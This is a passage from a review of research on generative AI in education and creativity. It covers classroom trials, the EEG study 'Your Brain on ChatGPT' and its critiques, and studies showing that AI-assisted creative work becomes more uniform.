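A larger trial had a positive result. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini chatbot, and the organization Fab AI randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students, to two groups. For eight weeks, one group used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of its weekly lessons, and the other had ordinary lessons. According to Contractor and Reyes, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a final test without AI. The students used Gemini in class with a teacher, so the result does not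 show what would happen if they used a chatbot alone at home.

In a smaller trial by Hou and colleagues (2026), 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured guide to asking it questions scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a later test than students who had only the lecture slides. Those who used the same AI without the guide scored 0.09 higher. Both estimates are rough because the trial had so few students, but in this trial the researchers, not the students, decided who got the guide.

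### Maths problems before and after ChatGPT

Experiments usually cover a few lessons or weeks. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looks at several years of ordinary study, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, where four of the five authors work. It compares word problems with graph problems. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are much harder to hand over to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

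The researchers measured how the gap between the two kinds of problems changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Anything that affected both equally, such as weaker students or a faster website, would leave the gap unchanged. Among college students, time spent on word problems fell by about 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems, which compounds to 27% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade, where children presumably had less access to chatbots.

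Data from college placement tests also suggest that students used AI. When students took these tests unsupervised, they too became faster at word problems relative to graph problems, but not when they were supervised. If students had become quicker readers or better at algebra, they should have sped up in both settings.

To measure learning, the researchers used 6,698 answers to questions that the program had added to supervised placement tests regardless of students' ability. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 53%, with a 95% interval from 46% to just under 60%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% chance to about 74%.

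Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both the fall in results on supervised tests and the rise on unsupervised ones. But the rise could come entirely from students using AI during the unsupervised tests, which would not show what they had learned. The fall could then have a separate cause, such as weaker reading, which would hurt students on word problems but not on graphs. The evidence for lost learning therefore rests mainly on the fall under supervision, and the evidence for that fall is only moderately strong (p = 0.037). The study times and test answers also come from separate datasets, so the researchers couldn't check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got the answers wrong. FutureEd points out that the researchers also couldn't see whether anyone was using AI, although it finds other explanations hard to think of.

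### Exam results across schools and regions

In a working paper, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and found a larger loss. According to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026), generative AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports the same figures and adds that average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, and that exam scores fell within six months. Contractor and Reyes write that the losses were concentrated among students who finished unusually quickly and got high homework marks, which suggests that they had AI do the work. Some of the fall in exam scores may have other causes if students take up AI when they are already losing interest in school.

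In the United States, *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) found no such loss. The analysis compares areas by how much ChatGPT use fell in the summers of 2023 and 2024, when schools were closed. A large drop suggests that much of an area's use had been for schoolwork. High-school test scores in areas with large drops were about what would be expected based on areas with small drops, across subjects and for both stronger and weaker students.

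The US result is good evidence against a large general decline up to 2024, but losses among individual students may barely show in regional averages. For example, if using AI for homework lowers a student's score by 0.2 standard deviations, and 50% of students do so in one area and 40% in another, the areas' average scores would differ by only 0.02 standard deviations. The result is therefore compatible with substantial losses among students who copy answers, provided there are not too many of them or other students learned more with AI.

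### Why the experiments disagree

The three main experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Bastani and colleagues | Barcaui | Contractor and Reyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the AI give answers? | Plain version yes, hint version no | Yes | Yes |
| What did controls do? | Solved the same problems with notes and a textbook | Researched without AI for almost twice as long | Read, searched and wrote for the same time |
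| Material | Practice on topics already taught | New topic | New topic |
| Delay before the test | None | 45 days | None, then one week |
| Test | Similar maths problems | Multiple-choice questions on concepts | Multiple-choice questions on facts and concepts, and an essay |
| Result for the AI group | Worse with the plain version, no different with hints | Worse | Better |

In some settings, it clearly matters whether the AI gives answers. In Turkey, students who could get solutions from the chatbot did worse than the controls, while those who got hints did not. The Middlebury students could also get ChatGPT to do the assignment, but they learned slightly more than the control group.

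The results may depend on whether the AI replaced the activity that the test measured. The Turkish exam required students to solve problems, and those who had copied solutions had missed practice at solving them. At Middlebury, ChatGPT mainly took over some of the drafting, which left more time for reading, and the test covered facts from the reading. Automation users handed over the writing and still did some of the reading, which would also explain why they did well on the multiple-choice questions but wrote no better essays later.

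How long the control group studies is just as important. Barcaui's control group studied for 2.6 hours longer than the ChatGPT users. The Middlebury students worked in a computer room with little else to do, and both groups spent the same time on the task. Contractor and Reyes stress that they measured learning per unit of time. Students at home can use AI to finish early and do something else, as the Chinese students and the college students using ALEKS seem to have done. ChatGPT could therefore help students learn more in each half hour but leave them knowing less at the end of term because they spend less time studying.

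The Brazilian and Middlebury students were both learning new topics but had opposite results, so the newness of the material cannot by itself explain why the studies conflict. A chatbot may still have more opportunity to help when the material is new. A student who has never heard of CRISPR needs an explanation, which ChatGPT can provide. A teacher had just explained the topic to the Turkish students, who mainly needed to practise.

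The length of the delay doesn't explain much either. The Turkish students' loss appeared immediately, and most of the Middlebury students' gain remained a week later. The Brazilian study had no early test, so we can't tell whether the gap there grew over the 45 days or existed from the start.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations by having students study the same topic with ChatGPT or without AI, and randomly assigning them to study for a fixed time or stop when they like. If lost study time is the main problem, ChatGPT users should do worse only when they can stop early. Testing both recall and problem solving would show whether students lose the particular skill they leave to ChatGPT.

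### Recall, skill and critical thinking

Most of these tests measured recall, understanding or a specific skill. The Turkish exams and the ALEKS questions tested mathematics. Barcaui's questions asked students to apply a concept or choose between plausible alternatives, which takes more than memorizing a definition but doesn't require weighing conflicting evidence. A student can do poorly on tests like these and still be able to recognize a bad argument.

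The Middlebury essays came closest to testing critical thinking. Students had to decide, for example, which obstacle to carbon capture was most important and defend their choice, but the clear improvements were in writing style and in answering the question asked. The use of evidence, which is more central to critical thinking, improved by 0.3 points out of 10, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Students who remembered more about the topic had more to write about, so a better essay a week later doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

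## Brain recordings during AI-assisted writing

A test given after an assignment can measure what students learned, but not how they were thinking while they did it. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays. Signals from different parts of the head were less closely related in people using ChatGPT than in people writing without any tools. The study could not show that ChatGPT harms the brain, though many readers took this result as proof that it does.

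### Three groups and four sessions

The participants were students and researchers at universities in the Boston area. In each session they had 20 minutes to write an essay answering a question like those in the SAT, a US college admission test. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* gives the example "should we always think before we speak?" One group of 18 could use only ChatGPT for information, another 18 could search Google without AI-generated answers, and the last 18 had no online tools. Each participant wrote three essays in separate sessions and stayed in the same group throughout. The study team interviewed participants after each essay, and teachers and an AI model scored the essays.

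Eighteen people came back for an optional fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. They all wrote about a topic they had already covered. The four sessions were spread over four months, but the original ChatGPT users wrote with it for only an hour in total, over three 20-minute essays.

### What EEG connectivity measures

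Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record tiny voltage changes when many nerve cells are active together. It tracks these changes from one millisecond to the next but locates their source only roughly. The blog post *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* borrows the writer Tim Urban's comparison of EEG to microphones on the outside wall of a stadium, which let you hear when the crowd cheers but not what anyone is saying.

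Software then separates the signal into frequency bands. *EEG assessment of artificial intelligence-generated content impact on student creative performance* describes alpha waves (8 to 15 cycles per second) as a sign of relaxed wakefulness and beta waves (15 to 32) as linked to concentration. These descriptions are rough, and no band corresponds to a particular kind of thought.

Kosmyna and colleagues estimated connectivity with the dynamic directed transfer function, which is based on a model that predicts the signal at each electrode from the recent signals at all of them. If earlier activity at electrode A helps to predict later activity at electrode B, the connection from A to B gets a higher value. One connection, from the back left of the head to the right side, had a value of 0.053 in the group without tools and 0.009 in the ChatGPT group. Being able to predict one signal from another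 doesn't prove that one brain area sent anything to the other, because a third area could have influenced both.

Overall, Kosmyna and colleagues found the strongest connectivity in people who wrote without tools, intermediate connectivity in the search group and the weakest in ChatGPT users. But Kosmyna told reporters that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad. According to Scientific American, high activity may mean that someone is deeply engaged, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or are overwhelmed.

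The groups' physical activity also differed, because someone composing an essay types for most of the session, while someone using ChatGPT spends more of it reading, clicking and editing. *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* points out that this alone could change an EEG. Another group that edited drafts written by a person would have helped separate the effect of AI from the effect of editing. If that group's connectivity had been as low as the ChatGPT group's, the cause would be editing someone else's text, whether or not AI had written it.

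### Quoting, ownership and essay scores

The behavioural results are easier to interpret. Minutes after finishing their essays, ChatGPT users were much worse than the other groups at quoting a sentence from them. They also felt the least ownership of their essays. The search group felt strong ownership, though less than the group without tools.

Both results may simply reflect who wrote the sentences. People remember text they have composed better than text they have pasted, and someone who says a ChatGPT essay isn't really theirs may be right. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about ownership in *Commentary on Kosmyna*. They also object that reciting one sentence is a poor test of learning, because understanding the argument matters more. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but, according to the commentary, did not report the answers.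 Zhi and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence that people remember less when they use AI, because their participants had to recall the content of the source documents.

The groups' ability to quote from their essays also didn't follow the same order as their brain connectivity. Kosmyna and colleagues write that "cognitive activity scaled down in relation to external tool use", so we would expect the search group to quote less well than the group without tools. Stanković and colleagues point out that the preprint found no difference between those two groups (p = 1). With 18 people in each, the study could have missed a small difference, but nothing suggests that searching the web impaired memory for the essay. Search users may have included well-known quotations, which are easy to remember, or remembered their sentences because they had written them.

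The evidence on essay quality is less clear. According to the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the ChatGPT group did worse than the group without tools on scoring and on neural and linguistic measures. Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence that using ChatGPT made performance worse. They ask for a more systematic comparison of essay quality, scored by both teachers and AI, to find out whether using an LLM improves or impairs writing. They also find that the preprint's discussion describes the group without tools as more satisfied with their essays, although that group was less satisfied than both other groups in the first session and never reached the level of the search group.

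### Cognitive debt and the fourth session

Kosmyna and colleagues use "cognitive debt" to mean that repeatedly relying on a tool like ChatGPT saves mental effort now but weakens independent thinking later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to taking on debt, because it saves time at first but causes problems later. Other researchers have since given "cognitive debt" different meanings, such as a software team's loss of shared understanding of its own system.

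A debt in this sense should appear once people work without ChatGPT, not as lower connectivity while they are using it. The claim therefore depends mostly on the fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without tools. Their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start.

The former ChatGPT users' results may reflect a lack of practice rather than cognitive debt. The group without tools had spent three sessions getting used to writing unaided in an EEG cap, while the former ChatGPT users had no such practice. Rewriting an essay on a familiar topic may also draw on different mental resources from writing about a new one, according to the neuroscientist Adam Green, quoted in Scientific American. To separate these explanations, Stanković and colleagues suggest adding groups that return to a familiar topic with the same tool as before.

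Connectivity rose in the people who switched to ChatGPT, which is even harder to reconcile with the theory that using ChatGPT lowers it. Kosmyna suggests that the timing of AI use may matter. Perhaps people who have already worked out their own argument compare it with ChatGPT's suggestions, which takes effort. That would fit Zhi and colleagues' finding that late access to a chatbot made essays less one-sided. But the participants were also using a new tool and returning to a topic they had already written about, and either could have raised connectivity.

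The preprint contradicts itself about how well people remembered their fourth essays. According to Stanković and colleagues, its results section reports that former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than people who had just switched to ChatGPT, while its discussion reports the reverse. The abstract, like the discussion, reports better recall among the people who switched to ChatGPT. This result can't show which group remembered better until Kosmyna and colleagues correct the discrepancy. Stanković and colleagues also found a figure that names a group switching from no tools to a search engine, although the study had no such group.

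### Sample size and the number of tests

Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, assuming four measurements per person. An effect of that size is equivalent to a d of about 0.6 between the highest and lowest groups if the third lies halfway between them. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, which by the same method would take about 100 people. With 54 people and three sessions, the chance of detecting such an effect is only about 50%.

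The small sample weakens some findings more than others. The difference in quoting was large enough to detect with groups of 18. The problem is much worse in the fourth session, when nine people switched in each direction. A comparison between two groups of nine has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if their averages differ by at least about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect for a psychological experiment. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance.

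Another problem with the EEG analysis is the number of statistical tests. With 32 electrodes, there are about 1,000 possible connections, and the researchers ran up to 1,000 tests for each type of comparison. If the groups did not differ, about 50 of every 1,000 tests would still give p-values below 0.05. Kosmyna and colleagues report using a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. But Stanković and colleagues note that the preprint doesn't state the false discovery rate it used or make clear which tests were corrected, and that it compares p-values with the ordinary 0.05 cutoff.

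How much this matters depends on results the preprint doesn't report. The connection with values of 0.053 and 0.009 had a p-value of 0.0002. Under the most common version of the correction, set at 5% and applied to 1,000 tests, it would remain significant only if at least four connections did. Another connection the researchers highlight, with p = 0.0025, would remain significant only if at least 50 did. Both conditions may well hold, but readers can't check them without the missing results. *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* overstates the problem when it predicts a great many false positives even after correction. A properly applied 5% correction would leave, on average, about one false positive in every 20 significant connections.

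Counting significant connections can also mislead. In the preprint, a connection is "significant" for a group if it is significantly stronger in that group than in another. One group could therefore have more significant connections even if the other had stronger connectivity on average, because a few very large differences can outweigh many small ones. The counts also don't all favour the same group. Stanković and colleagues found that ChatGPT users had more significant connections than people without tools in the beta band, and stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands.

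Despite these criticisms, it is still plausible that brain activity differs between people who write an essay themselves and people who have ChatGPT help write it. The claims about a graded effect of tools and a lasting debt are much weaker. Peer review might have resolved some of the reporting problems. Kosmyna and Hauptmann wrote in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025) that peer review had begun but was at a very early stage. In August 2026, the MIT Media Lab's page for the paper by Kosmyna and colleagues still listed it as a preprint.

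### How the study reached the public

Kosmyna and Hauptmann asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT makes people "dumb" or causes "brain damage", and not to call the findings "terrifying". More than a year later, *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study* (Betts, 2026) still described the results as "horrifying" in its headline.

The researchers' wording encouraged some of this. Their title includes the phrase "accumulation of cognitive debt", and in their abstract they write that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed" at the neural level. There is no standard for how much connectivity is good enough, so people can't underperform on it as they can on a test. On the website, the researchers are more cautious, calling the study preliminary and asking for research into "any potential changes in learning skills".

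### Other recordings of people working with AI

Other studies have not found a consistent drop in brain activity. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) compared high-school students who used AI in different ways and found no significant differences in EEG (all p-values above 0.29). This small pilot measured the strength of signals at the front of the head, not the connections between brain areas, so it makes very large differences less likely but doesn't directly contradict Kosmyna and colleagues.

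*Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training*, a randomized trial with dental students, used near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to estimate changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Students whose training included generative AI had significantly higher activation than the control group in all four regions examined, including areas involved in planning and movement. Neither this result nor the low connectivity found in essay writers is enough to show whether AI helps or harms people. The effect of AI on brain activity probably depends on what it gives people to do, because a chatbot that drafts an essay removes work, while one that is part of a training exercise may add some.

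Stanković and colleagues recommend comparing each person with themselves, since people differ greatly in how well they write. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) uses this design. Participants did four kinds of task in Microsoft Word, each in two equally difficult versions, one with the Copilot assistant and one without. The tasks ranged from more objective to more subjective, so the researchers could see whether AI's effect depended on the kind of work.

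Eye tracking can also help estimate effort, because pupils tend to widen when people think hard. The protocol *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* describes a trial that randomly assigns college students to write with or without ChatGPT while a computer records their eye movements and pupil size. The researchers also plan to assess the writing and examine whether effects differ with motivation, writing ability and critical thinking. Reading and changes in screen brightness can also affect pupil size, so this measure has some of the same problems as EEG.

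### What brain data add to behavioural tests

Brain recordings are most useful for tracking people's effort while they work. Dividing a recording into stages might show whether people using ChatGPT put in less effort while planning their argument, or only while waiting for and reading its replies. Kosmyna and colleagues did not divide the task this way, and they list this as a limitation of their study.

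To interpret these brain recordings, researchers need to know how people perform later. If ChatGPT users had lower connectivity but wrote equally good essays on new topics a week later, the tool probably saved them effort without making their writing worse. If their later essays were worse, the recordings could help show when they had missed useful practice. The larger experiments that tested people after taking the AI away measured later performance directly.

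## Quality and variety of creative work done with AI

Judges often rate works made with AI higher than works people made alone, but the AI-assisted works also tend to be more alike.

### Short stories with AI plot ideas

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) was the first influential paper to report this finding. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned participants to three groups: 95 wrote alone, 100 could request one three-sentence plot idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could request an idea did so. They could not copy and paste the ideas or write their own prompts.

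Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales without knowing which writers could use AI. The novelty score combined ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. Readers judged a story's usefulness by whether it suited its audience, could be developed into a full book and might be published.

| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% (0.21 points) | +8.1% (0.31 points) |
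| Usefulness | +3.7% (0.19 points) | +9.0% (0.45 points) |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The gains in quality were all less than half a point. Readers also enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more and found more plot twists in them, but did not find them funnier. The writers rated their own stories about the same with or without AI.

Before writing, participants took a quick test of creative ability in which they listed ten words as different in meaning as possible. Low scorers gained most from AI, while high scorers gained almost nothing. Access to up to five AI ideas raised the ratings of low scorers' stories by 10.7% for novelty and 11.5% for usefulness, to the same level as high scorers' stories.

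To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of all the others in its group. Stories by people writing alone scored about 90 out of 100, and access to one AI idea raised this by 0.87 points. Doshi and Hauser report the rise as 10.7% of the range of scores among people writing alone. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, misreport it as a 10.7% rise in similarity, when similarity rose by only about 1%. Judging from the published standard errors, the rise was roughly half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

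The AI-assisted stories were also closer to the AI's plot ideas than stories by people writing alone. Doshi and Hauser conclude that writers anchored on the plot they had seen. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* warns that researchers have not established a single anchoring mechanism behind the various effects of AI suggestions. Another, simpler cause in this experiment was that everyone with the same topic got ideas from the same prompt, so the ideas were alike before anyone started writing.

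Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use AI, because readers will like the story more, but if all writers use it, the stories will be less varied.

### Overlapping ideas in brainstorming

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, Lee and Chung (2024) gave people practical problems, such as choosing a gift for a teenager, inventing a toy or designing a dining table. Participants used ChatGPT (with GPT-3.5), searched Google or worked without either, and each submitted one idea. Judges rated the ChatGPT group's ideas more creative on average than those of either other group. According to Rice University's *ChatGPT could help people with creativity in everyday tasks, study says*, the judges included ordinary people and business experts, none of whom knew how participants had produced their ideas. ChatGPT helped more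 with incrementally new ideas than with radically new ones.

Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the original study's analysis and got the same results apart from minor errors. The benefits of using ChatGPT ranged from d = 0.32 to d = 1.88. They also note that judges rated ChatGPT's ideas about equally creative whether or not participants had modified them. In one experiment, people who spent longer on the task did not get better ratings (r = −0.08), although time is a rough measure of effort.

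The higher scores therefore seem to come mainly from ChatGPT's text, not from the people using it. *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) reports a similar result from a comparison of ChatGPT with US adults. People with AI help had ideas that scored higher for creativity than those of people without it, but ChatGPT's own ideas scored highest.

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School reanalysed Lee and Chung's data to see how much the ideas overlapped. When participants had to come up with a toy that used a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from those with ChatGPT shared a concept with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from the people working without AI was unique.

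Both results can be correct, because a judge who reads about only one breeze castle may reasonably find it original. Mack Institute's *New in Nature* quotes the researchers' warning that a brainstorm should produce more than "a line-up of sprinklers", even if the first sprinkler idea was original.

The 94% figure depends partly on how many people took part, because an idea counts as unique only if nobody else has it. With more participants, more ideas overlap even if nobody's thinking changes, so the figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT removed 94% of the variety. Across the five experiments, ideas from the ChatGPT group were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. These comparisons reused the same sets of ideas, so they are much weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments would be. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one experiment showed no clear drop, perhaps because its task left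 little room for variety.

Participants often typed similar prompts, which would make the replies similar too. The choice of model also affects variety. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's. One likely reason is post-training, in which developers adjust a model after its initial training to improve its answers. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026) notes that post-training usually makes a model's outputs more accurate but less varied.

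### Calculating similarity

Researchers usually measure sameness by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. For two texts with embeddings a and b, this is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b).

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Wan and Kalman's embeddings had 1,536 numbers each, none with a simple meaning. In an invented example, each toy idea has only two numbers, one for how much it involves building and one for how much it involves wind:

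- Breeze castle: (4, 3)
- Windmill: (3, 4)
- Hovering puck: (0, 5)

Each embedding has a length of 5, so the similarities are:

Castle and windmill: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96

Castle and puck: (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 25 = 0.60

Windmill and puck: (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / 25 = 0.80

The average is 0.79. If the third person proposes another breeze castle instead of the puck, the similarities become 0.96, 1.00 and 0.96, and the average rises to 0.97.

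Doshi and Hauser's method of comparing each text with the average of the others gives higher similarity scores than averaging the scores of pairs, because averaging the other texts cancels out some of what is peculiar to each. The average of the windmill and the puck is (1.5, 4.5), and the castle's similarity to it is 0.82. Its average similarity to the two separately is 0.78. For the same 32 stories by people writing alone, Wan and Kalman got about 91 out of 100 with Doshi and Hauser's method and 83 by averaging the pairs. Raw scores from studies that used different methods are therefore not comparable.

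The number of pairs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Wan and Kalman's 97 stories formed 1,520 pairs within the three groups, but one unusual story affects every pair it belongs to. A statistical test that doesn't allow for this will treat a few unusual stories as hundreds of separate observations.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, point out that embeddings mix meaning with style, so two unrelated stories could score as similar because a chatbot polished both in the same way. Paraphrasing can also increase measured variety without changing the plot. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found that AI models often paraphrased a story when revising it.

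Jo and Raghavan chose eleven measures of similarity in advance, seven based on embeddings and four on wording, to avoid depending on any one. In their short-story experiment, people with AI ended up with wording about as varied as that of people without it, but their stories remained more alike on most of the embedding measures.

A similarity score also describes a set of texts, not the people who wrote them, as *The convergence paradox* stresses. When nine people all submit a breeze castle, the set is less varied, but any of them might have had an unusual idea without ChatGPT.

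### Pooled estimates

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI working alone was about as creative as people working alone (g = −0.05). People using AI did slightly better than people without it (g = 0.27), but only 12 of the studies made this comparison.

Results vary widely around this average. Holzner and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.57 (a variance of 0.326). If the effects follow a bell curve around 0.27, AI would lower rated creativity in about a third of settings. Ordinary people gained 0.65 standard deviations, while academics and business professionals showed no detectable gain. People also gained more with GPT-3.5 than with the more capable GPT-4, but probably not because weaker models help more. Six of the 21 effects come from Lee and Chung's experiments, in which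 ordinary people used GPT-3.5, so the effect of the model is hard to separate from the effects of the people and tasks.

*Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pooled 44 studies and found a benefit twice as large, g = 0.54. It also reports signs of publication bias. Experiments with striking results may have been more likely to be published, which would inflate the pooled benefit. Non-experts gained more than experts, which agrees with Doshi and Hauser's finding about less creative writers.

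*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) examined only similarity. It combined 61 effects from 19 studies and found that people using AI produced more similar work. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a difference of d = 0.334.

| Meta-analysis | Gain in rated creativity | Loss of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Holzner and colleagues | 0.27 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.53) | 0.86 (0.40 to 1.33) |
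| *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* | 0.54 (0.27 to 0.81) | – |
| de Rooij and Biskjaer | – | 0.334 |

The two estimates of lost variety differ partly because Holzner and colleagues based theirs on only six effects from four studies with 1,017 people. Without one extreme result, their estimate falls to 0.66. They also list one of the four studies as a comparison between people and AI working alone, not as a study of people using AI. Text written entirely by AI tends to be more uniform than text people have edited, so including this study probably made the loss look larger.

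De Rooij and Biskjaer also covered a wider range of work. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that they included visual art, open-ended tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip, and essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and small in the real-world comparisons. Holzner and colleagues' studies covered stories, research proposals and business concepts, so their average leaves out some kinds of work where de Rooij and Biskjaer found weaker effects.

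The effect size d can also depend on whether researchers analyze individual stories or pairs of stories. Suppose AI raises average similarity by one point. If researchers give each story one score and those scores have a standard deviation of 2, d is 0.5. If they treat each pair of stories as an observation and the pairs' scores have a standard deviation of 4, d is 0.25.

De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate is the better guide to the average effect because it rests on many more experiments. A company whose staff use a chatbot to solve one narrow problem should still expect a larger loss of variety than this average. De Rooij and Biskjaer also report preliminary signs that people's work stays less varied after they stop using AI, but few studies have tested this.

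### Making AI-assisted work more varied

Wan and Kalman suspected that stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment became more alike because everyone's ideas came from the same prompt. They had a model write 300 plots in the style of ten personas, invented authors with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots from Doshi and Hauser's prompt. The most distinctive plots came from the persona Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and included a floating hotel that drifts into space.

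In the second part of the experiment, people wrote stories alone or with access to one or up to five of these plots. The AI-assisted stories were no more alike than the others. Each group had only 32 or 33 people, but the 95% interval for the effect of one plot on similarity runs from a decrease of about 1.5 points to an increase of 0.5, which excludes the increase of 0.87 that Doshi and Hauser found. Wan and Kalman used a newer model and had no group that received the original kind of idea, so the personas may not explain the whole difference. They also compared only the stories' variety and wording, so we can't tell whether readers would still have liked the AI-assisted stories more.

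Another approach is to have the chatbot do less of the creative work. Wan and Kalman cite an experiment with advertising copy in which similarity rose by 60% when AI wrote the text but by 32% when it reviewed what people had written. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help with 486 people in the United Kingdom, who looked for new uses for car parts such as cameras and speakers. Four employees in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas.

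| What GPT-4.1 did | Idea quality compared with no AI (d) | Change in variety after using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the person's idea | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Offered suggestions | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Gave facts and analogies, then asked questions | 0.36 | +0.07 |
| Chatted freely | 0.02 | – |

Only the rewriting and the questions clearly improved quality, and only the questions did so without reducing variety. The last column shows how far ideas moved from the average of the group's first ideas, so it could rise even if everyone moved in the same direction and ended up with similar ideas. But the researchers also compared the final ideas with each other and found much more variety with questions than with rewriting (d = 0.76). Free chat left ideas as varied as questions did, but it didn't improve them.

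People who received the questions reported much more mental effort than people whose ideas the AI rewrote (d = 0.86). In a sample of conversations, 90% of the people in the rewriting group accepted the AI's version without developing it further.

A bonus for originality can also make people's work with AI more varied. Jo and Raghavan asked 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write pitches for a digital camera. Half could use GPT-5 mini. Among both those with AI and those without, a randomly chosen half could earn a bonus for originality and the rest could earn one for technical quality. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. The stories mostly showed the same pattern, but this could be due to chance.

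When the bonus was for originality, people kept less of the AI's text: 67% of the three-word sequences in a typical pitch came from the AI, compared with 87% when the bonus was for quality. But AI-assisted work was still less varied than the work of people writing alone, and its technical quality was somewhat lower when the bonus was for originality. Experienced AI users tended to keep more of the AI's text, so familiarity with the tools doesn't seem to solve the problem.

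The story writers in this experiment had up to five minutes to plan before they could open the chatbot, but their stories still became more alike. Even so, planning first may preserve some variety. Li and colleagues divided story writing into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, and gave each stage to a different person or a new session of GPT-4 Turbo. Readers rated the stories' creativity at 5.10 out of 7 when AI did every stage and 4.35 when people did. On a scale where 0 means identical, variety was 0.19 for AI and 0.53 for people.

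Li and colleagues found that stories were more varied when a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest than when AI did everything, and their creativity ratings were no lower. When people did the revising instead, variety also increased, but readers found the stories less creative. Li and colleagues used work done entirely by AI as their baseline, whereas Jo and Raghavan compared AI-assisted work with work done entirely by people. Both results are therefore compatible with human planning restoring part of the variety lost by using AI.

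Meincke, too, recommends starting with human ideas, along with varying the prompts and using five different models. Using several models may help less than he hopes. Dolan describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which 22 chatbots and 102 people took the same verbal creativity tests. The answers from different chatbots were more alike than the answers from different people. When Wenger and Kenett raised the randomness setting to get more variety, the chatbots produced nonsense. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) calls this sameness within and across models an "Artificial Hivemind". Wan and Kalman's results give more support to varying the prompts. In the Bocconi experiment, training people in causal reasoning made their ideas more varied.

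### When only the best idea counts

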